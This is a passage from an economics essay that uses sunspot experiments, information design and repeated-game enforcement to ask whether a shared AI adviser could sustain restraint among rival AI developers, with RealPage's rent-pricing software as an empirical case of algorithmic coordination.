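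In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Arifovic and Jiang (2014) tested whether people behave this way by having groups of ten play depositors at a bank. In each of 50 rounds, everyone chose whether to withdraw or wait. Waiting paid best if enough people waited, but those who waited could lose everything if too many withdrew. Before each choice, all ten saw the same forecast of whether many or few people would withdraw. The instructions explained that the forecasts were random and that the experimenter knew no more than the players did. In six earlier practice rounds, however, the experimenters had set the withdrawals in advance to match the forecasts.

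The effect depended on how many people had to wait for waiting to pay more than withdrawing. The table shows averages over six groups.

| Share that had to wait | Withdrawals after a "few" forecast | Withdrawals after a "many" forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 |
| 90% | 8.1 of 10 | 8.8 of 10 |

In these two versions, people mostly ignored the forecasts because the payoffs already made one choice look obvious. When 70 percent had to wait, four of the six groups followed the forecasts throughout. In those groups, an average of about 0.4 to 2.1 people withdrew after a "few" forecast and 7.8 to 8.5 after a "many" forecast. The bank never ran out of money after a "few" forecast, but it ran out in 71 to 86 percent of rounds after a "many" forecast. The other two groups followed the forecasts for 20 to 26 rounds and then withdrew regardless of the forecast.

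Arifovic and Jiang conclude that public announcements have the most power when people are unsure what others will do, and that officials should choose their words especially carefully at such times. They mention a June 2008 letter in which Senator Charles Schumer questioned whether the bank IndyMac could survive. Some people blamed the letter for a panic among the bank's depositors. But a senator's letter may contain real information, so it is much weaker evidence for sunspots than the experiment is.

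A larger experiment found a weaker effect. In *Ten Isn't Large!* (2020), Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues recruited more than 1,200 people for the same kind of game, some in groups of ten and some in groups of 78 to 90. With the payoffs that had earlier produced the strong effect, only two of twelve small groups settled on following the forecasts, while five settled on withdrawing and five on waiting. All eight large groups settled on withdrawing, although one had first followed several changes in the forecast. In a safer version, where only half the group had to wait, every group, small or large, settled on waiting.

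Random announcements are therefore an unreliable way to control people, and the risk of a sunspot release seems confined to situations where restraint is neither obviously right nor obviously hopeless. In the danger model, that would mean an r somewhat above 5 percent, although the experiments don't establish an exact range. The number of leading AI companies is much closer to ten than to eighty. According to Arifovic and colleagues, Fehr and colleagues also found that pairs responded to sunspots, but in a game where all equilibria had the same payoff.

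A language model could produce a sunspot without anyone intending it. If its answer to a borderline question varies from run to run and two companies both see the same run, chance decides which answer they get. Both might know this and still follow the answer because each expects the other to. Companies might also come to associate a particular phrase or the release of a new version with going ahead. Taking the majority answer from many runs would not remove such associations.

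### A public message that provokes conflict

An adviser's owner might also want restraint to fail. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) studies how an outsider with a known agenda can start a conflict just by talking. Two leaders, A and B, each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. A dovish leader loses d if the other is hawkish, and a hawkish leader gains µ if the other is dovish. Being hawkish also has a cost that only the leader knows. Leaders with a very low cost are always hawkish, and those with a very high cost are always dovish. If d is greater than µ, a leader has more reason to be hawkish when the other is hawkish, as in a stag hunt.

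A provocateur now sends a message that both leaders can see. Everyone knows that he wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. He also knows A's private cost. His message works, even if neither leader likes or trusts him, because he sends it only when A is a moderate who would otherwise be dovish but would become hawkish out of fear. B knows this strategy, so after the message he expects A to be hawkish and becomes hawkish too, unless his cost is too high. A expects this reaction and becomes hawkish, as B feared.

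Silence also makes matters worse. B learns from it that A is not one of those moderates, who would have been dovish without the provocateur, so B has more reason to worry. For example, if d is 8, µ is 2, and each leader's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the equations give these results.

| | No provocateur | Provocateur |
|---|---|---|
| A is hawkish | 50% | 68% |
| B is hawkish | 50% | 61% |
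| Both are dovish | 25% | 13% |

The provocateur sends his message only 13 percent of the time. When he is silent, B is still hawkish 58 percent of the time.

A pacifist outsider has no such power in this game. He would always send whichever message made B less hawkish, so his messages would reveal nothing and B would ignore them. If µ is greater than d, as in chicken, the provocateur has no influence. The pacifist can then persuade A to back down, but this makes B more hawkish.

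An AI adviser could acquire the provocateur's main advantage, his private knowledge of A, because companies that ask it for advice may tell it a lot about their plans. If its owner wanted the race to continue, the adviser could frighten both companies with a public statement, even if both knew the owner's motive. An owner known to want restraint in all circumstances could not calm them the same way. In Kuang and colleagues' experiment, advice seemed to become useless when the adviser's interest was known, but that adviser had no private information about the players.

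The message in this model reveals something about A, so it is not a sunspot. Without it the game has only one equilibrium, so a random announcement would have no effect. The two leaders also can't just agree to ignore the provocateur. Baliga and Sjöström note that Aumann's objection applies, since each leader would urge the other to stay calm whatever he planned to do himself. A leader who stays calm may also look weak to his own public. The provocateur loses some of his power if people think he may be uninformed, because his silence then reveals less. A company could achieve something similar by not telling a shared adviser anything that the adviser's owner could use.

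### Permitting restraint and guaranteeing it

An adviser that only permits restraint leaves the joint rush possible too, and a sunspot or a provocation may be enough to trigger it. To guarantee restraint, the adviser would have to leave the rivals with no other equilibrium. Information design is the study of what someone can achieve by choosing what others learn, without controlling their actions or payoffs. Its usual method assumes that when several equilibria are possible, people will choose the one the designer wants, but a newer branch assumes they will choose the one that is worst for the designer.

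No adviser can pass the harder test in the danger model above. If the rival proceeds, the danger exists anyway, and a developer that restrains only gives up a payoff of 1. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to proceed, however high r is and whatever the adviser says. A guarantee requires some circumstances in which a developer would restrain even if its rival did not.

Suppose, then, that a second project adds to the danger. There is a 60 percent chance that the step is harmless. If it is dangerous, the chance of disaster is 15 percent if one developer proceeds and 22.5 percent if both do. The loss from a disaster is still 20. In the dangerous case, restraining gains a developer 2 if its rival restrains (15 percent of 20, minus 1) and 0.5 if its rival proceeds (the extra 7.5 percent of 20, minus 1). In the harmless case, restraining leaves a developer worse off by 1 whatever its rival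 does, although both would still be better off if both restrained than if both proceeded. The adviser knows which case it is, but the developers know only the odds and the adviser's rule.

| The adviser's rule | How often both restrain | Could both proceed despite advice to restrain? |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommend restraint | 100% | Yes |
| Announce which case it is | 40% | No |
| Warn publicly in every dangerous case and a third of harmless ones | 60% | No |
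| Warn privately, with numbers, in every dangerous case and five sixths of harmless ones | 90% | No |

The last two figures are limits that a designer can approach but not reach. If the adviser always recommends restraint, a developer gains 0.2 by obeying if it expects its rival to obey, but loses 0.4 by obeying if it expects its rival to proceed, so both obeying and both proceeding are equilibria. The public warning is stronger because it is rarer. A developer that hears it is two thirds sure of danger, which is just enough to make restraint worthwhile even if the rival proceeds.

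The private warnings do better because they keep each developer uncertain about its rival. The adviser secretly draws a whole number from a very long range, then sends that number to one developer and the next number to the other, along with the warning. It tosses a coin to decide who gets the lower number. In a small share of dangerous cases, it instead sends both the number 1.

- A developer that receives 1 is nearly certain that the step is dangerous, so it restrains whatever its rival does.
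- A developer that receives 2 thinks its rival is about equally likely to have 1 or 3. A rival with 1 will restrain. Even if a rival with 3 would proceed, an even chance of restraint is just enough, because the developer would gain 1/3 if its rival restrained and lose 1/3 if it proceeded.
- A developer that receives 3 knows that a rival with 2 will restrain, so it restrains too, and the same argument covers every higher number.

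In the electronic mail game, a chain of doubts like this one made restraint impossible. Here the adviser instead starts the chain with a developer that is sure to restrain, so the doubts rule out the joint rush.

Mathevet, Perego and Taneva solved a symmetric problem of this kind, with two players and two states, in 2020. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, gave a general solution for games in which each player has two actions and finds one of them more attractive the more others choose it. They replace the obedience constraint with a stricter condition called sequential obedience. The designer invites players to act in some order, possibly random, and each must be willing to accept even if they expect only those invited earlier to accept. The order can be hypothetical, since all the players may receive their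 messages at once.

The difference between permitting an outcome and guaranteeing it can be large. In Morris and colleagues' main example, two firms decide whether to invest. If the designer can count on the best equilibrium, one firm always invests and the other usually does, for an average of 1.9. If the designer has to plan for the worst equilibrium, the average is 1.5, and the firms either both invest or both stay out. Under fairly broad conditions, the best guaranteed policy always has this all-or-nothing form, even if the players' payoffs differ somewhat. Acting together strengthens each player's incentive to invest, so the designer can guarantee more investment. The adviser best able to guarantee restraint by two developers would therefore also release both at the same moment.

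*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (Farhadi and Chli, 2026) turns the theory into a short procedure for systems of independent software agents. The designer scores each possible state of the world, sorts the states by score, and recommends the cooperative action in every state above a cutoff. In simulated examples of vaccination and technology adoption, the procedure did as well as a full search for the best policy. Designs that checked only ordinary obedience, meaning that each agent would follow its recommendation if the others did, had better predicted results. But those results depended on agents coordinating on the equilibrium the designer hoped for.

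Giving two companies the 90 percent guarantee would be hard in practice. The numbered warnings have to stay private. If the companies compared notes, they would both know that the step was only about 44 percent likely to be dangerous, and a joint rush would be possible again. A joint session, though useful for permitting restraint, could guarantee it at most 60 percent of the time. The adviser would also have to warn about many steps it had assessed as harmless and refuse to give its real estimate to anyone who asked. A company that received the number 40 could be sure of its rival only after forty steps of reasoning, far more than people managed in the canteen game.

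### Games that no adviser can change

Some games have only one correlated equilibrium, and in those games an adviser that only makes recommendations cannot change what rational players do. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) examines when a game has a single outcome even if players can delegate their choices to an intermediary, such as a platform or an AI agent. The weaker kind of intermediary in the paper cannot punish players who leave, but it can do everything a recommending adviser can. If it cannot change the outcome, neither can the adviser.

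They identify exactly which games have this property when the single outcome involves no randomizing. Each player must have one action that guarantees a certain payoff whatever the others do, and any other combination of actions must lower the players' total payoff. These conditions only need to hold after suitably rescaling each player's payoffs and, if necessary, adding or subtracting amounts that depend only on what the others do. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma qualifies, with a joint rush as its single outcome.

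So do many two-player contests, in which rivals spend effort to win a prize. In the broad classes that Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg study, if a contest has an equilibrium in which each player has one clearly best level of effort, no intermediary of this kind can lead the players to anything else. They were concerned with collusion, in which two contestants agree to make little effort and share the prize, so a regulator would welcome the result. They list research and development races among the applications. If the race between two AI developers is of this type, an adviser cannot persuade them either to slow down or to speed up. The result does not cover a race dangerous enough to create a stag hunt.

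The unique equilibrium can also be joint restraint, even if some developers would proceed if the others did. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, suppose one developer had to pay a penalty of slightly more than 7 for proceeding. It would then restrain whatever its rival did. The rival, knowing this, would get 9 by restraining and 8 by proceeding, so it would restrain too, without facing any penalty. Joint restraint would be the only correlated equilibrium, and no sunspot or provocation could change that as long as both developers knew the payoffs. A single company could accept such a penalty in a binding contract that its rival can read.

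## The adviser as referee in a long rivalry

A binding contract can penalize a developer for proceeding. Rivals who expect to meet again can also do so themselves, by withdrawing their own restraint. This makes restraint possible even in the prisoner's dilemma, where an adviser could not help developers that met only once.

Suppose the two developers play the prisoner's dilemma from the first table every few months, with no known last round. Each restrains until somebody proceeds, and after that both proceed forever. Let δ be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with the current one. The weight is low if the developer is impatient or thinks the rivalry may soon be over. Restraining forever is worth 2/(1 − δ). A developer that cheats gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

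2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ,

which means δ must be at least 1/2. Cheating gains 1 once and then costs 1 in every following round.

Restraint depends on the rivalry having no known last round. In a known last round, neither developer can be punished later for proceeding, so both proceed. Since they will proceed in that round regardless, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Even with no known end, both proceeding in every round remains an equilibrium, so repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

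### A public verdict

This calculation assumes that each developer can see what the other did. But a training run with too little human review happens inside a company's data centers, and rivals may get only hints of it. If each developer acts on its own hints, A may retaliate for something B never did, and B will then see A's retaliation as an unprovoked violation. With five companies, some may think the arrangement is over while others still keep to it.

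A shared adviser could act as a referee, examining the evidence after each round and declaring publicly whether a violation had occurred. The developers would restrain until it found a violation, and proceed after that. The adviser has no power to punish, but neither developer gains by ignoring it. After a finding of violation, each developer expects the other to proceed, so its best reply is to proceed too. After a finding of no violation, each expects the other to restrain in the next round, so even a developer that is sure the adviser missed something does best to restrain and preserve the arrangement.

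The adviser will make mistakes, however. Let d be the probability that it declares a violation when a developer has cheated, and f the probability that it declares one when nobody has. Let G be the total extra payoff a developer expects while the arrangement stands, compared with permanent retaliation. The arrangement yields 1 extra in the current round and survives to the next with probability 1 − f, so G = 1 + δ(1 − f)G, or

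G = 1/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

Cheating gains 1 at once. It also raises the chance of collapse from f to d, which costs δ(d − f)G. Restraint pays if that cost is at least 1, which works out to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + d − 2f).

If the adviser catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent rounds, the weight on the future must be at least 0.59. A false alarm counts twice in the formula because it makes the verdict depend less on whether someone cheated and makes the arrangement less worth preserving. The following figures keep d at 0.8.

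| Innocent rounds flagged | Weight on the future needed | Chance that honest developers get through ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.56 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.59 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.63 | 35% |
| 20% | 0.71 | 11% |
| 30% | 0.83 | 3% |
| 40% | Restraint never pays | – |

If the adviser flags 40 percent of innocent rounds, a violation is still twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent round, but no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint. The adviser also has to choose its standard of proof. If it lowered the standard to catch 95 percent of violations, and flagged 20 percent of innocent rounds as a result, the weight the rivals must place on the future would rise from 0.59 to 0.65. An adviser whose verdicts set off retaliation should therefore usually accept missing some violations to avoid flagging more innocent rounds.

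### Punishments short enough to survive a mistake

Permanent retaliation is wasteful when the verdict may be wrong. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel that faces the same problem. Its members see the market price, which can fall because one of them secretly produced too much or because demand was weak. When the price drops below a threshold, they compete for a fixed period and then return to the agreed output. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war is caused by weak demand, but the members still fight them because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

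If the developers retaliate for T rounds and then return to restraint, the condition becomes

δ[1 + (1 − δ^T)(d − 2f)] ≥ 1.

With d = 0.8, f = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter cheating. Each developer then averages 1.92 per round, compared with 1.69 if retaliation is permanent. Less patient developers, with δ = 0.6, need six rounds. One round is never enough with these payoffs, because a cheater gains 1 now and loses at most 1 later.

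Even a short punishment may be difficult to carry out. Cheating does not pay under this arrangement, so everyone has good reason to think a finding of violation is a false alarm, and everyone would be better off returning to restraint immediately. Developers that can talk to each other may agree to do so. But if they are known to forgive after a single round, the threat of punishment no longer deters anyone.

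Myerson (2019) found a related weakness in politics, where leaders are tempted to deny what they owe the supporters who helped them gain power. When the parties can renegotiate, a leader in his model cannot recruit any supporters unless those supporters form a court that could bring the leader down.

An adviser that can identify the violator makes a better punishment possible, in which the violator restrains for one round while its rival proceeds, and then both restrain again. The violator gets 0 in that round instead of 2, so it loses 2δ for a gain of 1 from violating, and with perfect detection the required weight is again 1/2. At that weight the violator will also accept the punishment, because refusing earns it 1 now but only postpones the bad round. The rival gets 3 in the punishment round, so it has no reason to forgive. The drawback is that one company takes the dangerous step with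 the adviser's approval, so a payment would be safer.

### Referees without force

The best-known example of such payments comes from medieval merchants. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models the law merchant, a body of commercial rules that private judges applied at the Champagne fairs of the 12th and 13th centuries. The judges could do little to a trader who had gone home. In the model, traders play a series of prisoner's dilemmas and never meet the same partner twice. They could punish a cheat they had never dealt with if everyone knew everyone's history, but when nobody knows anything about a partner's past, the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat.

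The judge supplies just enough information. Before a deal, each trader pays a small fee to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment. A trader who has been cheated can then complain, at some cost, and the judge awards damages. Paying damages is voluntary, but the judge records any refusal, and nobody deals honestly with a trader who has an unpaid judgment. Damages must cost the cheat at least what he gained and cover the victim's cost of complaining, but they must cost the cheat less than his future trade is worth, or he will not pay. Milgrom and colleagues give an example in which cheating earns seven times as much as an honest trade, the fee takes a third of the honest profit, and half of any damages is lost in transfer. Honesty is still an equilibrium if traders value the next trade at least 0.9 times as much as the current one.

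Only traders who have paid for a query may complain later, so each has a selfish reason to check his partner, although the checking mainly protects others. An AI adviser could copy this rule by accepting complaints only from companies that submit to its inspections.

The judge may be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report a false judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. Traders refuse to pay if they expect one payment to lead to endless demands, and the judge only loses a fee. Milgrom and colleagues found it harder to stop a trader with a real judgment against him from bribing the judge to keep quiet. That is probably the worse danger for AI companies too.

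Historians dispute the example. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that public institutions rather than private judges enforced contracts at the fairs. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that some researchers doubt whether the law merchant existed as a legal code. The model still shows that a judge without coercive power could sustain honest trade, but the fairs are weak evidence that this happened.

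A referee's record also has to distinguish cheating from justified punishment. Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, describes a society in which people take turns needing help and giving it. Everyone starts in good standing, and a person loses it by refusing to help somebody who has it. If people care enough about the future, everyone helps. But if people see only whether the person in front of them helped last time, they can't tell a selfish refusal from a deserved one, and Gintis shows that the rule of helping breaks down. Seeing any fixed number of past actions doesn't prevent this. Two developers with only a list of each other's training runs would face the same ambiguity. A simple public label showing whether each is in good standing would remove it.

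Gintis sees social norms in general as correlation devices, which he calls choreographers. He adds that the choreographer must have at least as much information as each player, a condition an AI referee would rarely meet. His example is a police officer who is supposed to report every crime but is sometimes offered a bribe. The norm cannot adjust to a bribe that only the officer knows about, so it survives only if officers are willing to follow it even when breaking it would benefit them. A company will nearly always have more information than the adviser about its own opportunities to cheat. Its compliance may therefore depend partly on whether its staff take the rule seriously.

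Milgrom and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on what cheating is. Hadfield and Weingast (2010) drop that assumption in *What is Law?*. In their model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, who each have a private view of which shortcuts are wrongful. Only a boycott by both buyers can deter the seller, and neither buyer can predict what the other will object to. An institution with no power to punish solves the problem by publicly classifying conduct as wrongful or not.

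Each buyer joins a boycott even when the other was the victim, provided the public classification agrees with its own view often enough. A buyer that stayed out would reveal that it no longer found the system worthwhile, and the seller would stop fearing boycotts. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that law can coordinate enforcement only if its classifications are unambiguous. They derive familiar features of law from this need, including general rules, stability and neutral judges. "Little human review" would be a poor rule because each company could read it differently in good faith. The adviser would need a definition that lets a company predict the verdict before it starts a training run.

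*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) applies similar reasoning to governments. Officials respect limits on their power when they expect citizens to resist violations together, but citizens have different interests and struggle to agree on the limits by themselves. A constitution can serve as a focal point, a solution people choose because each expects the others to choose it, even if its limits are no one's ideal. An adviser's definition of a violation could work the same way, even for companies that would have drawn the line elsewhere.

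### What the referee should keep to itself

A referee may sustain restraint better by withholding some of what it learns. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, describe graphite producers who passed around a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales, so that they all saw only the total. Other cartels sent their figures to a trusted intermediary that returned only totals. Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that information helps members detect cheating and adapt their plans to conditions, but also helps each member choose when and how best to cheat. They prove that this last effect can outweigh the other two when firms have divided up the market and each agrees to stay out of the others' territory.

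*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a bidding ring that used the same idea. When the ring feared defection, it did not tell the designated losers the planned winning bid, which made it harder for them to undercut that bid by just enough to win.

*Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, by Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), works out what an intermediary should hide to maximize a cartel's profit. Landlords' use of shared rent-setting software partly motivated the paper. In its basic model, firms are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high. The intermediary therefore reports the exact level of demand when demand is below a cutoff, and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cutoff, so the firms never know when the temptation is greatest.

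The developers' game has a simple equivalent in which the gain from cheating in a given round is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal odds, depending on how close the rival is to a breakthrough, and only the adviser knows which. With perfect detection and permanent retaliation, restraint in every round requires δ/(1 − δ) to be at least as large as the gain the developers expect. If δ is 0.55, δ/(1 − δ) is 1.22, so developers that know only the average gain of 1 restrain in every round. If the adviser tells them the gain each time, they can sustain restraint only in the half of rounds when it is 0.5.

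The secrecy fails if the companies can work out the temptation for themselves, and they often know a good deal about their own progress. Still, the example suggests that a referee should publish its verdicts and be much more careful with the data behind them. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 1992 result by Kandori that seems to conflict with this. When players act only on signals that everyone sees, more precise signals never hurt, because the players can agree to ignore the extra detail. But nobody can hold a company to an agreement to ignore what it has learned privately.

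### Steps that leave no next round

Retaliation deters only if it still hurts when it comes. Suppose that a developer that proceeds alone has a probability w of gaining a lead so large that its rival can never catch up, and that such a lead is worth 3 in every later round. With perfect detection, the required weight on the future rises from 1/2 to

1/(2(1 − w)).

A 20 percent chance of a decisive lead raises the level of patience needed for restraint to 0.63, and a 40 percent chance raises it to 0.83. At 50 percent, no amount of patience is enough. If the referee declares a violation only after one side has gained a decisive lead, the declaration comes too late to enforce restraint.

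Slow detection has a similar effect. If cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds, δ^k must be at least 1/2, so a delay of four rounds requires a weight of at least 0.84. Both problems are smaller when the companies divide restraint into stages too short for a cheater to gain much before the others can respond. Anthropic's six-week delay was about the right length for such a stage, although it did not depend on anyone else's conduct.

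Retaliating in kind is also a strange remedy if the step endangers everyone, because a company that answers a reckless training run with one of its own adds to the danger. The merchants in Milgrom and colleagues' model could punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him, which harmed no bystanders. AI companies would need a comparable punishment, such as withholding data or contracts, and it would have to be severe enough to deter cheating without the threat of a retaliatory run.

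Very long restraint is also hard to sustain because even a small yearly chance of breakdown accumulates. An arrangement with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk of failure would have to be about 1 in 9,500. Short punishments do not solve this, because a single lapse may be enough to end the arrangement when the prohibited step is irreversible.

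Political institutions have rarely come close to such reliability. An abstract on PolicyEd of *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, by Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast, cites research by Elkins and colleagues that puts the median life of a democracy at sixteen years. If the rate of failure is constant, that is a risk of about 4 percent a year. The comparison should worry anyone who expects a referee to protect the long reflection that Ord and MacAskill describe, although constitutions differ from arms agreements and some last far longer than the median.

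New entrants add to the risk, because they may never consult the adviser. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in each round that an outsider takes the step and makes everyone else's restraint pointless. The required weight on the future rises only from 0.5 to 0.56, so the existing companies would still have reason to keep to the arrangement. But there is a 65 percent chance that an outsider ends it within ten rounds.

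According to Milgrom and colleagues, the Champagne fairs dealt with outsiders by admitting only people in good standing. They concede that their model does not explain how news of cheating at one trading center reached another. An AI developer can likewise train its models in a country where the referee's findings have no effect. The closest equivalent to the fairs' control on entry would be the few firms that sell advanced chips and computing time, if they turned away customers that the referee had found in violation or that refused its inspections.

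## Landlords who shared a pricing adviser

American landlords provide recent evidence that rivals will follow an adviser that cannot compel them. Their case is better documented than that of the medieval fairs, which is doubtful. Many landlords set rents with software from one company, RealPage, which recommends prices that they are free to reject.

According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) on its settlement with RealPage, two of the company's products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, used landlords' confidential records of rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy to recommend rents to competing landlords. A third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relied on data that each landlord typed in. RealPage also made more than 50,000 phone calls a month to ask landlords about rents and vacancies, according to a government complaint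 that Sugaya and Wolitzky quote.

A manager who opened YieldStar saw the recommended rents and could accept or review them. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) cites a ProPublica report that managers accepted 80 to 90 percent of recommendations. That is close to the 7/8 that the stag hunt requires, but it is not evidence of coordination on its own, since a landlord would also accept good advice about its own market. The software also had rules called guardrails, which overrode the model and, according to the Justice Department, tended to push rents up.

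By 2023 RealPage's products covered about 4.2 million apartments, or 10 percent of US rentals and more than 30 percent of those in buildings with at least 20 units. The share was far higher in some places. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention 92 percent in Irvine, California.

### Why keeping rents up is restraint

For a landlord, restraint means keeping the rent high, and proceeding means cutting it to take tenants from rivals. Suppose each landlord has no costs and rents out 12 − 2p + P apartments, where p is its own rent and P is the average rent its rivals charge. If each landlord chooses the best rent for itself, they all charge 4. Their combined profit would be highest if they all charged 6. The table shows one landlord's profit.

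| | Rivals charge 6 | Rivals charge 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord charges 6 | 36 | 24 |
| Landlord charges 4 | 40 | 32 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but here mutual restraint harms outsiders. When all landlords charge 6, tenants pay 50% more, and each landlord fills 6 apartments instead of 8.

Real rental markets have the same conflict between individual and joint interests. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building that raised its rent by 1 percent on its own would lose about 3.3 percent of its tenants. If all the professionally managed buildings in their data raised rents by 1 percent together, they would lose only 1.3 percent.

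Some of the people involved seem to have understood this. Sugaya and Wolitzky quote a landlord whose first goal was to avoid being "the reason any particular sub-market takes a rate dive". RealPage often told clients that a rising tide raises all ships. These remarks do not prove that the software kept rents up. An adviser that only makes recommendations cannot produce restraint in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so if RealPage's software did, landlords must have had some further reason to follow it.

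### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim combined annual rent and occupancy data from the 50 largest metropolitan markets for 2005 to 2019 with their own record of which management companies used which software. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings, about a quarter of which used pricing software.

Some of the software's effect came from helping landlords respond to demand, not from restraint. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged less than similar buildings without it and had fewer vacancies. During the recovery they charged more and had more vacancies. The lower rents in the recession are good evidence for this, because coordination to keep rents up would have had the opposite effect.

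Coordination is harder to detect in a boom, when better forecasts also raise rents. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared neighborhoods and found that where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Better forecasts should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, so this pattern suggests coordination. It could also arise if costs were higher where the software was popular.

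To account for costs, they estimated how renters in ten cities choose among buildings and then compared two explanations of the rents. One is competitive, with each owner maximizing its own profit, and the other is that owners who use the same software maximize their joint profit. Owners maximizing joint profit worry less about losing a tenant to another user's building, so the second explanation implies a larger markup, the gap between the rent and the cost of providing the apartment.

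The study had no data on those costs, but subtracting each explanation's markup from the rent gives the cost it implies. If an explanation is right, the unexplained part of its implied costs should be unrelated to things that affect demand and competition but not costs. The test compares how much each explanation violates this condition, and a score above 1.96 is statistically significant evidence for joint profit maximization.

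| Landlords compared | Score |
|---|---|
| RealPage users, 2009–2017 | 2.93 |
| LRO users, 2009–2017 | 2.67 |
| Users of either product, 2018–2019 | 1.48 |

LRO belonged to a competitor until RealPage bought it in December 2017. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant evidence that RealPage users and LRO users coordinated before the purchase. This is some of the best evidence that the shared adviser mattered, because a general tendency among large landlords to keep rents high should have appeared across the two products too. The lower score after the purchase fits RealPage's statement that it kept the two databases separate.

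The paper estimates that coordination added $25 a month to the average user's rent in 2019. Slides that Calder-Wang and Kim presented six days later give $53. The paper includes both figures and explains that the $25 estimate treats YieldStar and LRO users as two separate groups, while the $53 estimate assumes that RealPage would eventually maximize the joint profit of all its customers. The test did not find significant evidence of such full coordination after the merger, so $25 is the better estimate of what had happened by 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper's annual total of $1.5 billion is too high for its monthly figure.

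The test only shows which of two simplified explanations fits better. Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the algorithm and do not claim to know how coordination arose. They warn in their slides that the result is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

### Separating shared information from collusion

A shared adviser could change rents just by telling landlords more about the market, even if each landlord then competed as hard as it could. To rule this out, an economist has to know what landlords could have done with any information the software might have given them. *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium and the Comparison of Information Structures in Games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2013) develops the concept of Bayes correlated equilibrium, which lets an economist work this out.

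It extends correlated equilibrium to players who are also uncertain about the state of the world, such as the strength of demand. A mediator sees the state and privately recommends an action to each player, with probabilities that can depend on the state. For a recommended action s and an alternative t, the obedience constraint becomes

Σ π(ω) p(s, x | ω) × [u(s, x, ω) − u(t, x, ω)] ≥ 0.

Here π(ω) is the probability of state ω, and p(s, x | ω) is the probability that the mediator recommends s to the player and x to the rivals in that state. The sum runs over all states and all recommendations to the rivals. With only one state, this is the ordinary obedience constraint.

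The concept is useful because the Bayes correlated equilibria of a game are exactly the outcomes that could arise in equilibrium under some arrangement of information. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a short proof. Whatever players know, their equilibrium choices produce a joint pattern of states and actions that satisfies the condition, because no player gains by switching. Conversely, if a pattern satisfies the condition and each player learns only its own recommended action, obeying is an equilibrium.

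The rent example shows how this can separate information from collusion. Suppose the 12 in the demand formula is an average, and demand is equally likely to be weak (9) or strong (15). Landlords charge 4 if none of them knows which it is. If they all know, they charge 3 when demand is weak and 5 when it is strong. Private hints could produce many other patterns of rents, but in every Bayes correlated equilibrium the average rent is 4 and no rent is below 3 or above 5.

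An average rent of 5 would therefore need another explanation, such as higher costs. If providing an apartment costs c, the average competitive rent rises to 4 + 2c/3, so an average of 5 would imply a cost of 1.5. If the true cost is clearly lower, neither costs nor shared information can explain the rents.

Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues apply this reasoning to RealPage in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026). They start from Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates of demand and work out which costs could make the observed rents a Bayes correlated equilibrium, without assuming anything specific about what the software told landlords. They add one restriction, called a mean-preserving contraction. In the example, it means that landlords' estimates of demand must average 12 and cannot be more spread out than 9 and 15, because information can at most reveal the true demand.

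The method divides rents into two groups. Better information could explain rents in what Calder-Wang and colleagues call a "gray zone", but colluding landlords could also choose them. Rents above that zone require strategies that punish landlords over time for cutting prices. The abstract of their preliminary draft does not state how much of the rent increase belongs to each group.

The same question would arise if two AI developers that shared an adviser both held back from taking a step. The adviser might have convinced them that the step was too dangerous, in which case each would be acting on its own estimate of the payoffs. If they showed more restraint than any information could justify for a developer acting alone, that restraint would depend on what they expected to happen after a violation.

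### When the supplier becomes a cartel manager

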